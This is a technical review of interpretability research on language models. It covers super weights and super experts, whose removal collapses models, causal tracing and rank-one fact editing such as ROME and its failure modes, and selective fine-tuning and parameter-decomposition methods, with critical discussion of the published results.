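The effect can reach later tokens through attention. Each layer rescales a token's vector before using it. If one or two enormous values dominate the vector, the rescaled version is nearly the same whatever the token was. This gives attention heads a fixed target, and many of them direct most of their attention there, a pattern known as an attention sink. Attending to the sink lets a head leave the current token's vector almost unchanged. Yu and colleagues found that attention sinks persisted after they removed super weights, so although losing the sink would disturb many heads at once, it does not explain the collapse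 in the models they tested.

They also removed the super weight from Llama-7B and put the super activation back at the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35.1% to 50.1%, a little over 40% of what the model had lost. This may be an overestimate, because two of the seven scores, 56.93% and 70.01%, match the original model's to the second decimal place, which could be a copying error. Perplexity fell only from 1,211 to 721. Measured by training loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, restoring the super activation undid only about 10% of the damage. The super weight acts on every token, so much of its effect may come through tokens that have no super activation.

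Averaged over 500 prompts, removing the super weight from Llama-7B made the model about twice as likely to predict "the" as the next token, five times as likely to predict a full stop and ten times as likely to predict a comma. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. The edited model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress common filler words. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that any damage that stops a model from using the context makes it fall back on the most frequent words and punctuation. Comparing the edited model with one damaged equally badly in another way would help to distinguish between these explanations.

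### Finding a super weight in one run

Each output of a down projection is a sum over all neurons of the neuron's activation times its weight for that output. If one neuron's activation and weight are both exceptionally large, their product dominates the sum. Suppose a neuron's activation is 200 and its weight is 3, while all the other neurons together contribute 2. The output is 602, and 600 of that comes through a single weight.

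Yu and colleagues use this to find super weights with a single short prompt and no test data:

1. Run the prompt and record the largest input to the down projection and the largest output from it in every layer.
2. Look for a layer where both values spike.
3. Read off the weight's location. The large input identifies the neuron and the large output identifies the position in the residual stream.
4. Set that weight to zero and repeat until the spikes have mostly gone.

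The spikes yield only candidates, and the test of a candidate is whether removing it harms the model. Ranking weights by absolute value alone ignores the activation, which is half of the product. (Wanda's pruning score includes both.)

### Compressing a model without losing its outliers

Developers often save memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, which is called quantization. The simplest method divides the range between the smallest and largest values into equal steps and rounds each value to the nearest step. With 8 bits, Yu and colleagues set the step size to the range divided by 127. If the values range from −1 to 1, the step size is 2/127, or about 0.016. Adding a single value of 1,000 increases it to 1,001/127, or about 7.9, so every value between −1 and 1 rounds to the same number.

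Their remedy is to replace the super activation with a typical value, round everything, and then restore the super activation at its original precision. On WikiText-2, Llama-7B had a perplexity of 5.68 in the original 16-bit format, 5.83 with plain 8-bit rounding and 5.74 with the super activation preserved. SmoothQuant, a more elaborate method that needs sample data, reached 5.71. The remedy also helped OLMo-7B, where plain rounding raised perplexity from 7.51 to 8.70 and preserving the super activation brought it down to 7.80. In Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, it reversed a quarter or less of the increase in perplexity caused by rounding.

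The researchers clip outlier weights before rounding and then restore only the super weight. This lets larger blocks of weights share one rounding scale, which saves space. Two earlier compression methods protected super weights without singling them out. AWQ enlarges important weights before rounding, and it multiplied Llama-7B's super weight by 12. SqueezeLLM keeps 0.05% of weights at higher precision, including the super weights.

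Increasing a super weight has much less effect than removing it. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors of up to 3 and chose the factor that gave the highest average accuracy. Llama-7B improved from 70.1% to 70.5%, and three other models improved by 0.1 points or less. These gains may be partly luck, because the researchers chose each factor by its score on the same tests.

### The 2026 replication

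In July 2026, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the removal test in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They removed super weights from five models, at locations they attribute to Yu and colleagues. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice school science questions where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
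|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

This confirms the original finding, and in the two OLMo models perplexity rises by more than three orders of magnitude. A model that gave equal probability to 50,000 tokens, roughly OLMo's vocabulary size, would have a perplexity of 50,000. The edited OLMo-7B was almost that bad at predicting text but, unusually, still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly.

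Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to the way the test is scored. The researchers compare how well the model predicts each of the four answers and count the best-predicted one as its choice, so the model does not have to write an answer. If an edit makes the right answer 10,000 times less likely and the wrong ones 20,000 times less likely, the model still gets the question right. Scoring cannot be the whole explanation, since accuracy on the same test fell to chance in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The number of weights removed may also matter, because Yu and colleagues listed four super weights for OLMo-7B and the replication removed two.

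The replication also tested whether the prompt affects which weights produce spikes. Across 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, nine weights in OLMo-1B were among those producing the largest spikes every time. Another four did so in at least half of the passages, and 58 did so at least once. The nine are spread over layers 1 to 12 of a 16-layer model, whereas the two weights whose removal destroyed OLMo-1B's output are in the same early layer. Some weights that produce a spike on every passage are therefore not known to be indispensable. All the passages came from one collection of Wikipedia articles, so the results may not apply to code or conversation.

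For five other models, the researchers instead chose weights by absolute value, removing the two largest down-projection weights from Gemma-2-9B-it, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and three Llama models (3.2-1B, 3.2-3B and 3.1-8B-Instruct). This changed perplexity by less than 0.2% in every model and hardly affected accuracy. The researchers write in the abstract that the damage from removing super weights "does not universally apply to all LLMs".

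That conclusion does not follow from this test, because size is a poor guide to super weights. The original study had already shown that removing 7,000 very large weights did little harm to Llama-7B. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, searched one of the five models, Llama-3.2-1B, for activation spikes and found four candidate super weights, all belonging to one neuron. After they removed the candidates, the model answered a simple equation with endlessly repeated word fragments. Removing random weights left its answer intact. This evidence is a sample answer, not a score over a whole test, but it strongly suggests that the replication missed super weights in this model. The other four models may or may not have them. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that a search based on spikes might find weights that ranking by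 size misses.

### Training only the selected weights

If a few weights matter so much, training only those might be an efficient way to adapt a model. Subramanian and colleagues trained sets of 100 to 8,192 weights on ARC-Easy questions and froze the rest of the model.

| Weights trained in OLMo-1B | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.65% |
| 100 selected weights | 25.30% |
| 4,096 selected weights | 26.30% |
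| The 4,096 selected weights and their neighbours in the matrix, about 36,900 in all | 25.59% |
| 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix | 64.18% |
| A rank-8 LoRA adapter on the down projections | 68.77% |

Training the selected weights reduced accuracy to chance, and the same happened in OLMo-7B. The loss on the training examples fell while perplexity on other text rose sharply. The random weights also came from down projections and excluded the selected ones, so neither the number of weights trained nor the choice of matrix explains the collapse.

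The random control was run only once, on one model. Its gain of 3.5 points over the untrained model may be noise, since results varied about as much elsewhere in the paper. One run with an ordinary LoRA adapter reached 66.88%, while ten runs with different random seeds averaged 62.90%. The gap of almost 38 points between the random and the selected weights is far too large to be explained by this variation.

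The researchers conclude that a weight's importance does not imply that it can be usefully trained in isolation. Their experiment supports a narrower claim because most of the weights they trained were probably unimportant. They give inconsistent accounts of how they chose these weights. In the method description and results captions, they say they took the largest weights, but in the limitations section they say they used the locations found by Yu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues listed only two super weights for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B, so at most four of the 100 weights in the smallest set could have come from their list. Nobody had shown that removing any of the others does harm.

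Changing the few real super weights may have caused all the damage, or training many very large weights may be harmful even if none of them is a super weight. Distinguishing these explanations would require training the two known super weights alone, and then training thousands of large weights without those two. The random weights matched the selected ones in number and matrix type, but not in size. On average, the selected weights in OLMo-1B were 58 times as large as their neighbours.

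The learning rate may also have contributed. AdamW, the method that updated the weights, moves each weight by a similar amount per step even when their gradients differ greatly, but the same movement has a larger effect where the neuron's activation is larger. Changing a weight by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01 if the activation is 1, and by 2 if the activation is 200. All the runs used the same learning rate, and a rate that is safe for random weights could wreck a model when applied to a super weight. The paper proposes, but does not test, a feedback loop in which large activations produce large gradients and ever larger updates. Its other theoretical argument is that optimisers of this kind make smaller updates to super weights, which would be the opposite effect.

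The paper also reports that freezing parts of a LoRA adapter at the super weights' coordinates made no difference. However, the adapter was on the attention matrices and super weights are in the down projections, so the frozen entries shared only row and column numbers with them. The result therefore provides little evidence about super weights. The collapse also does not rule out training a selected part of a model, which other researchers have done successfully with heads and neurons chosen for a particular behaviour.

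### Super experts

In an ICLR 2026 paper, Su and colleagues found that some experts in mixture-of-experts models are indispensable, even though these models have many experts. They searched the layers where massive activations form for experts whose down projections produce extreme outputs. They counted an expert as a super expert if its largest output was in the top 0.5% and exceeded a tenth of the highest value in the model. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest outputs of three experts were 744, 540 and 430, while the next highest was 63.5. The same three stood out on English, Chinese, mathematical and programming text, and in four versions of the model with different amounts of further training.

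The researchers then made the models skip these experts whenever the router chose them. The scores below are averages over nine standard tests for models that answer without extended reasoning, and over five harder tests for models that reason at length first.

| Model | Experts removed | Average score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8% → 49.4% | 3.84 → 6.23 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3% → 43.9% | 6.31 → 10.75 |
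| Qwen3-30B-A3B, without reasoning | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2% → 55.0% | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4% → 4.0% | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6% → 1.8% | 3.33 → 5.18 |

Removing the same number of random experts, even from the same layers, changed the averages by less than half a point. A stricter control used experts in the last layer that also produce extreme values, but too late to create massive activations. Removing three of these from Qwen3 left its perplexity at 8.71, so extreme outputs alone do not make an expert indispensable. The DeepSeek-R1 result is less striking than it looks, because five of the model's ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token.

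DeepSeek-R1 shows the opposite pattern to OLMo-7B. Its perplexity rose by only 56%, but its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 97.6% to 4.0%. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, so it misses errors that compound as the model writes a long answer. On these problems, the edited models tended to repeat a phrase until they reached the length limit. Neither perplexity nor a multiple-choice test is enough to detect this kind of damage.

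In Qwen3, the router gives the super experts very high scores for the first token, and together they build up its massive activation over three layers. Removing all three eliminated the massive activation and reduced attention to the first token by about 90%. Yu and colleagues had found that attention sinks survived the loss of a super weight. The difference may be due to how much of the massive activation remains. In a vector with one value of 1,000 and 4,096 others of size 1, the large value makes up 99.8% of the vector's length. If it falls by 75% to 250, as the super activation did in Llama-7B, it still makes up about 97%, and the rescaled vector hardly changes. If it disappears completely, the fixed target for attention disappears too.

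In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a small test by the company Ceramic, Wesel (2025) asked whether single weights are also indispensable in mixture-of-experts models. Wesel looked for layers where both the input and the output of an expert's down projection exceeded 50. All four models had candidates, but only Qwen3 stopped writing coherently when Wesel removed them. Its super weights were in the three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Su and colleagues also found one super weight in each of these experts, all writing to position 940 of the residual stream, and removing them made the model repeat itself.

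Some of Wesel's spikes appeared with Yu and colleagues' demonstration prompt but vanished in an average over 100 varied prompts, so using one prompt can produce false candidates. Wesel's search could also miss super weights, because it does not cover spikes at only one end of the down projection, and large spikes of this kind remained after the candidates were removed. The accuracy check used only 570 questions. Without its super weights, Qwen3 still scored above chance on these questions but wrote nonsense in conversation. Similarly, OLMo-7B kept most of its ARC-Easy score.

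Wesel suggests that Qwen3 differs because its training balanced the experts' workload over a very large batch of text, which lets experts specialise more. The test included no training runs that could check this. Mixtral and DeepSeek also have super experts, so specialised experts are evidently not unique to Qwen3, although the importance of the super experts in those two models may not depend on a single weight.

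Researchers also disagree about what these weights do at the end of a text. Su and colleagues found that internal features linked to super weights in Llama-3.2-1B respond strongly to the marker that ends a text. They suggest that without super weights, a model can no longer detect when to stop. In Wesel's test at ordinary settings, Qwen3 without its super weights often stopped immediately, because removing them had made the end marker more likely. Wesel had to make the model's output much more random to obtain the long strings of nonsense.

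### Models trained without massive activations

The fragility may be avoidable. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. The standard design had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Rescaling each block's output before adding it to the residual stream reduced the largest activation to 520 and perplexity to 9.8. Another way of limiting the values that blocks read reduced it to 153, with a perplexity of 10.0. Attention sinks remained in both versions, so models can form them without massive activations. Some designs that let the model scale down each head's output removed both the sinks and the massive activations, with little increase in perplexity.

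*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the makers of LongCat-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model, added a penalty during training to suppress massive activations. A model without massive activations may have no super weight like the one in Llama-7B, but confirming this would require removing weights from such a model, which Sun and colleagues did not do.

Super experts continue to matter for compression. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, November 2026) compared ways of choosing which experts to delete from a model. Deleting the experts least often selected by the router failed on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and the paper traced the failure to a single super expert. How often a model uses an expert is a poor guide to the expert's importance, just as a weight's size is a poor guide to the weight's importance.

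## Editing a stored fact: where tracing points and where edits work

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a language model predicts "Paris". Researchers can make it predict "Rome" instead by changing one matrix, and the change holds even when they reword the prompt. However, the place where a fact is easiest to detect is often a poor guide to where an edit will work.

### Tracing the fact

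Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching for locating stored facts. They add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens to obscure the subject, then restore one internal vector at a time to its value in the normal run. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 90% in the normal run and 5% with noise on "Eiffel Tower". If restoring one vector raises it to 45%, that vector has an indirect effect of 40 percentage points.

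Repeating the restoration for every token and layer maps where the information is. Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On average, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token ("Tower" in this example) in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

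The researchers concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers look up facts about a subject after the model processes the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

Tracing results are less stable for a single fact than for the average across facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports tracing the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the wording "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". The three wordings therefore give three candidate layers for editing this fact.

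### Writing a new value with ROME

Meng and colleagues also proposed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats a down projection W as a memory. The activations of the layer's neurons form a key, k, and the matrix returns a value, Wk. To store a new value v\* for the key k\*, ROME replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- k\* is the key for the subject: the neurons' activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name.
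- v\* is the output that makes the model answer "Rome". Gradient descent finds it, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the subject remains a tower.
- Wk\* is the output that the original matrix gives for the same key.
- C is the sum of kkᵀ over many keys from Wikipedia text. It records which neurons are usually active, and which are active together.
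- Λ is the vector that the edit writes, pointing from the old value to the new one.

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*. Many matrices would return v\* for this key, and ROME uses the one that least changes the outputs for the other keys.

The matrix C⁻¹ limits how much the edit disturbs other inputs. Suppose there are only two neurons, k\* = (1, 1), and C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because ordinary text activates the first neuron much more. Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.01, 1), and the denominator is 1.01. An input that activates only the first neuron receives 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, of the change, and one that activates only the second receives 99%. The edit therefore acts mainly through the neuron that ordinary text activates less.

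In GPT-2 XL, 8,000 numbers specify this rank-1 update, which changes 10.24 million weights, about 0.7% of the model.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false facts. After edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 100.0% of cases with the original prompt and 96.4% with rewordings. They also tested related subjects for which the old answer is correct, such as the Louvre when the old answer is "Paris". The correct answer was more likely than the new one for 75.4% of these, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer on the new fact did almost as well on rewordings (87.9%) but much worse on related subjects (40.4%).

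Edits of this kind work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still name the tower when asked for a famous landmark in Paris, because changing that answer takes a separate edit.

### Comparing tracing with editing, fact by fact

Meng and colleagues found that ROME worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, which matched the tracing results. But both results are averages over many facts. If tracing locates individual facts, an edit at layer 6 should work better for a fact traced to layer 6 than for one traced to layer 18.

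Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. They traced 652 facts that the model already knew and edited each one with ROME at nine different layers. They measured an edit's success by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

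If "Rome" rises from 2% to 51%, the score is 0.49/0.98, or 0.5.

The correlation between the rewrite score and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME scored similarly at most layers, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the 94.7% therefore probably reflects poor results at layer 28, where no later attention layer can carry a change at "Tower" to the end of the prompt. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored edits on rewordings and related subjects, and when they used other editing methods,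 a second model and a second set of facts.

They also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success on any of these tasks. The relationship was clearest when they trained the model to answer correctly despite noise on the subject, which almost reproduces the tracing procedure. Even then, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

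Hase and colleagues still see some value in tracing. It helped to identify the subject's last token as important, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others.

### Why an edit can work away from the traced layer

Causal tracing restores values the model itself produced and measures whether they bring back the old answer. ROME can instead write any value that produces the new answer, including one the layer would never produce by itself.

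Suppose layers 12 to 16 together give "Paris" a lead of 5 logits over "Rome", while layer 6 contributes nothing. Tracing points to layers 12 to 16, but an edit at layer 6 could still write a vector that eventually adds 9 logits to "Rome". The later layers would still support "Paris", but "Rome" would lead by 4. Hase and colleagues suggest that edits override stored information in this way, and that many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to. But they note a difficulty for this explanation, since later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, so where an edit enters ought to matter.

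*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows mathematically that if changing a layer's neuron activations at a token along one direction switches the answer, some rank-1 edit to that layer's down projection produces the same output at that token. An edit can succeed only if such a direction exists, but the layer need not normally use that direction to recall the fact.

A successful edit is weak evidence of where a model stores something. Wang and Veitch (2025) showed this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They picked the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated true from false answers. Adding steering vectors at these heads made the model more truthful, and clearly more so than adding them at random heads. They then trained the best rank-1 edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits,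 random sets often did as well as the selected one, and both came close to an edit of all the heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five worked as well. Random heads had done worse in the first test because the steering vectors were far from the best edit at those heads.

However, immediate success may be the wrong test of an edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compared editing components that look up a fact with editing components chosen for their effect on the output. In two Gemma models and Llama-3-8B, edits to the lookup components were more robust. Differently worded prompts were less likely to bring back the old answer, and retraining on half of the edited facts restored the rest slowly or not at all. So even if location matters little for making the model say "Rome", it may matter more for removing the old answer, "Paris".

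Work from 2026 also found that tracing is only a rough guide to where edits succeed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. The rank correlation across layers between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested. The LLaDA result is compatible with that of Hase and colleagues because it compares layers, whereas they compared individual facts at a given layer. In a test on Gemma 3, which handles images and text, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports 95.2% success at layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% at the last three layers. The traced layers did better on a harder test of generalisation (75.0% against 70.9%) but worse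 on a harder test of leaving other knowledge intact (17.4% against 19.8%).

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses gradients for the old and new answers, instead of tracing, to choose which layers to edit. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses tracing, but to split an edit across layers. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions of a rule had their largest effects in layers 2 to 4, and worked examples had theirs in layers 13 to 15, so the method edits both groups of layers.

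### Collapse after a single edit

A small number of ROME edits severely damaged the model, but ROME's average scores did not show this. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applied each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of each of three models and counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000.

| Model | Edits that caused collapse | Original perplexity | Perplexity after the worst edit |
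|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 68 | 179,838 |
| GPT-J | 85 | 50 | 184,391 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 37 | 7,751 |

These edits are at most 0.4% of the total, but after the worst ones the models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice tests and could almost never supply the last word of a passage. The usual check on unrelated facts could miss the damage. One edit, which changed the maker of the software Motion from Apple to Microsoft, passed that check perfectly while raising GPT-2 XL's perplexity to 6,275.

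In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of most dangerous edits was a single common word at the start of the prompt, as in "Arthur is located in Illinois". The subject "Eiffel Tower" does not fit this pattern, because other tokens always come before its last token.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found the cause in ROME's released code. The formula uses the averaged key k\* throughout, but the code replaced it in some places with k°, the key for the prompt without random text in front. The denominator became (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk°, which can be close to zero when the two keys differ greatly, making the update very large.

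Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, explained why this happens only for certain subjects. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that caused collapse, which makes the update 240 times as large if the numerator is the same. A subject at the start of the text can attend only to itself, and its key is unlike the same word's key later in the text. Llama-2 avoids the problem because it places a special marker before every text. When the researchers removed the marker, Llama-2 also collapsed on such subjects.

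The 21 cases specific to Llama-2 all had subjects ending in a full stop, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr.", and Yang and colleagues did not explain them. Full stops, like first tokens, can trigger the massive activations described in the previous section, so the two groups of failures may have the same cause.

Using k\* throughout, as the formula requires, prevents the collapse. In the follow-up by Yang and colleagues, the highest perplexity in GPT-2 XL after any of the dangerous edits fell from 26,085 to 71. But the new fact then appeared in only 5% of these cases, because the test prompts still began with the subject and produced the unusual key. Placing random text before the prompt raised that rate to 100%, but success on reworded prompts was only 17%, so these facts still can't be edited properly.

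### Many edits and realistic tests

Real use would involve many edits to the same model. When Yang and colleagues applied 107 of the dangerous edits in sequence, the model collapsed in fewer than 60 edits for nearly every combination of method and model. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each update over several layers, did not collapse GPT-2 XL, but only 23 of its 107 edits succeeded. Editing 107 ordinary facts with the original ROME barely changed Llama-2-7B's perplexity.

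Gupta and colleagues used the corrected ROME code to make 5,000 edits in sequence to GPT-J. The new answer ranked above the old one for 97.9% of facts, compared with 62.4% with the original code. But the correct answer still ranked higher for only 59.5% of related subjects, compared with 80.6% when each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model. Performance on other tasks also declined gradually.

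Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that even single edits worked less well than reported. They used six methods, including the corrected ROME, to correct Llama-2-7B-chat's answers to questions it had got wrong. The edited models answered 38.5% of these questions correctly on average, compared with about 96% in earlier work. ROME scored 58.5%, but it scored 95.5% on the same questions under the tests normally used in editing research, so the difference came from the method of testing.

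One flaw in those tests is that they supply the correct answer's earlier tokens as the model writes. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model is given "Horacio" before it has to produce "Coppola", even if it would have begun with another name. The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, so if that answer is "Rome", a model that would write "Rome, or rather Paris" passes. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence and let the models answer normally, average success was about 10%.

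A model can also repeat a new fact without using it in related contexts. If a model has fully adopted the false fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it should recommend a flight to Italy to see it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how far implanted facts carry over in this way and found that direct edits to a model's mechanisms failed to implant them deeply. Fine-tuning on many generated documents consistent with the new fact often succeeded, although facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile.

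### Tracing several components together

Causal tracing usually restores one place at a time, or a few neighbouring layers, and so can miss components that matter only in combination. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, a paper at the ACL 2026 conference, search for a whole set at once. They give each component a setting m between 0 and 1 and mix two versions of its output:

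output = (1 − m) × normal output + m × output from the altered prompt

Unlike Meng and colleagues, they insert altered values into a normal run, so they test which components are necessary, rather than sufficient, for the answer "Paris".

Gradient descent adjusts all the settings together to maximise the combined effect. One penalty, proportional to the sum of the settings, keeps the set small. Another, proportional to m(1 − m) for each setting m, is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each setting towards 0 or 1. The algorithm gradually strengthens both penalties and stops when the set is small enough.

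In GPT-2 medium, the goal was to find the fifth of the attention heads with the greatest joint effect on a measure of gender bias. Ranking heads by their individual effects took 2.8 minutes and gave a set with an effect of 0.201. Building the set one head at a time, by adding the best remaining head at each step, reached 0.224 but took nearly six hours. The new method reached 0.218 in 1.6 minutes. Simple ranking sometimes does better, though. For a tenth of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 0.450 and the new method scored 0.366.

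On CounterFact, the method found groups of feed-forward outputs with much larger joint effects than the groups found by simple ranking, but the published comparison used DistilGPT2, a very small model. Yan and colleagues suggest that the selected components could guide later edits. They did not test whether changing those components stores a new fact better than changing others, a test that tracing failed in GPT-J.

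### Choosing where to store new knowledge

Developers can look for the weights that seem to matter least to a model, rather than those that store related knowledge. In *LoKI*, a paper at the AAAI 2026 conference, Wang, Ping and colleagues take this approach to limit the abilities a model loses during fine-tuning. They train models on whole tasks, not single facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location.

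LoKI divides each down projection into rows, each holding all the weights that write to one position in the residual stream. It estimates each row's contribution on questions from 57 subjects by scaling the row's output from zero to its actual value in seven steps and averaging the gradient. It then trains only the lowest-scoring rows, taking the same number from every layer. It uses equal numbers partly because Hase and colleagues found that edits in one layer can override information from another.

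Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to use software tools and then measured its relative loss on six general tests. DoRA, in the table below, is a variant of LoRA.

| Method | Parameters trained | Tool-use accuracy | Average loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 42 million | 58.3% | 16.1% |
| DoRA | 43 million | 58.9% | 4.9% |
| LoKI, 30% of rows | 563 million | 58.9% | 1.2% |
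| LoKI combined with LoRA | 16 million | 57.2% | 1.3% |

LoKI by itself changes far more parameters than LoRA but does less damage. The rows it selects still contribute to general performance, since setting the lowest-scoring 1% to zero reduced performance on the general tests by 11.4%, compared with 36.7% for the highest-scoring 1%.

Spreading the changes over the layers seems to matter more than choosing rows with low scores. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, training 10% of rows with an equal quota per layer lowered general test results by 8.9%. Without the quota, training the lowest-scoring rows lowered them by 30.5%, and training the highest-scoring rows lowered them by 39.0%. These comparisons do not include random rows with an equal quota, so they do not show how much of the benefit depends on the scores. For this model, Wang and colleagues also used lower learning rates when they trained more rows,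 and smaller updates could themselves reduce forgetting.

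## Rewriting one piece of a small model by hand

Someone can use ROME to edit a matrix without knowing what the rest of it does. Braun and colleagues instead split the matrices of a small language model into simple pieces, looked for pieces with recognisable functions, and then rewrote one by hand. They call this way of splitting matrices adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, published it in May 2026. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and the researchers trained it on a large collection of text.

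### Splitting the matrices

VPD rewrites each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-1 matrices:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term UVᵀ is a subcomponent, with V as its read direction and U as its write direction. Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out.

There are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum, and VPD looks for one in which the model needs each piece only occasionally. For example, a model may store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but removing that fact from the weights should not change how it finishes a sentence about the colour of the sky.

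VPD trains a second network alongside the decomposition to predict how much each subcomponent matters at each token, as an importance g between 0 and 1. VPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask that can take any value from g to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between, and the model's output should be the same in every case.

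The measure of "the same" is KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the next token. If the original model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the altered model gives it qᵢ, the divergence is

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%. If the altered model gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.37. If it gives them 89% and 11%, the divergence is 0.0005.

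### The training objective

VPD minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

- Adversarial reconstruction is the KL divergence between the original and the masked model when gradient ascent chooses the masks, within their permitted ranges, to do as much damage as possible.
- Stochastic reconstruction is the same divergence with masks drawn at random.
- Importance minimality is the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens, where p is a positive number. It keeps the number of important subcomponents low.
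- Frequency minimality multiplies each gᵖ by log₂(1 + F), where F is that subcomponent's total of gᵖ over the whole batch of text. It penalises subcomponents that are important often.
- The last term penalises the size of Δ, so that the subcomponents account for nearly all of the matrix.

The loss includes the frequency term because a single rank-1 subcomponent can do two unrelated jobs. Braun and colleagues saw subcomponents that took part in one computation when their dot product with the input was strongly positive and in another when it was strongly negative. A subcomponent that is fully important on 1,000 tokens in a batch adds a penalty of 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970, before averaging. Two subcomponents that are each fully important on 500 tokens add about 8,970 together, so training favours splitting the jobs between them.

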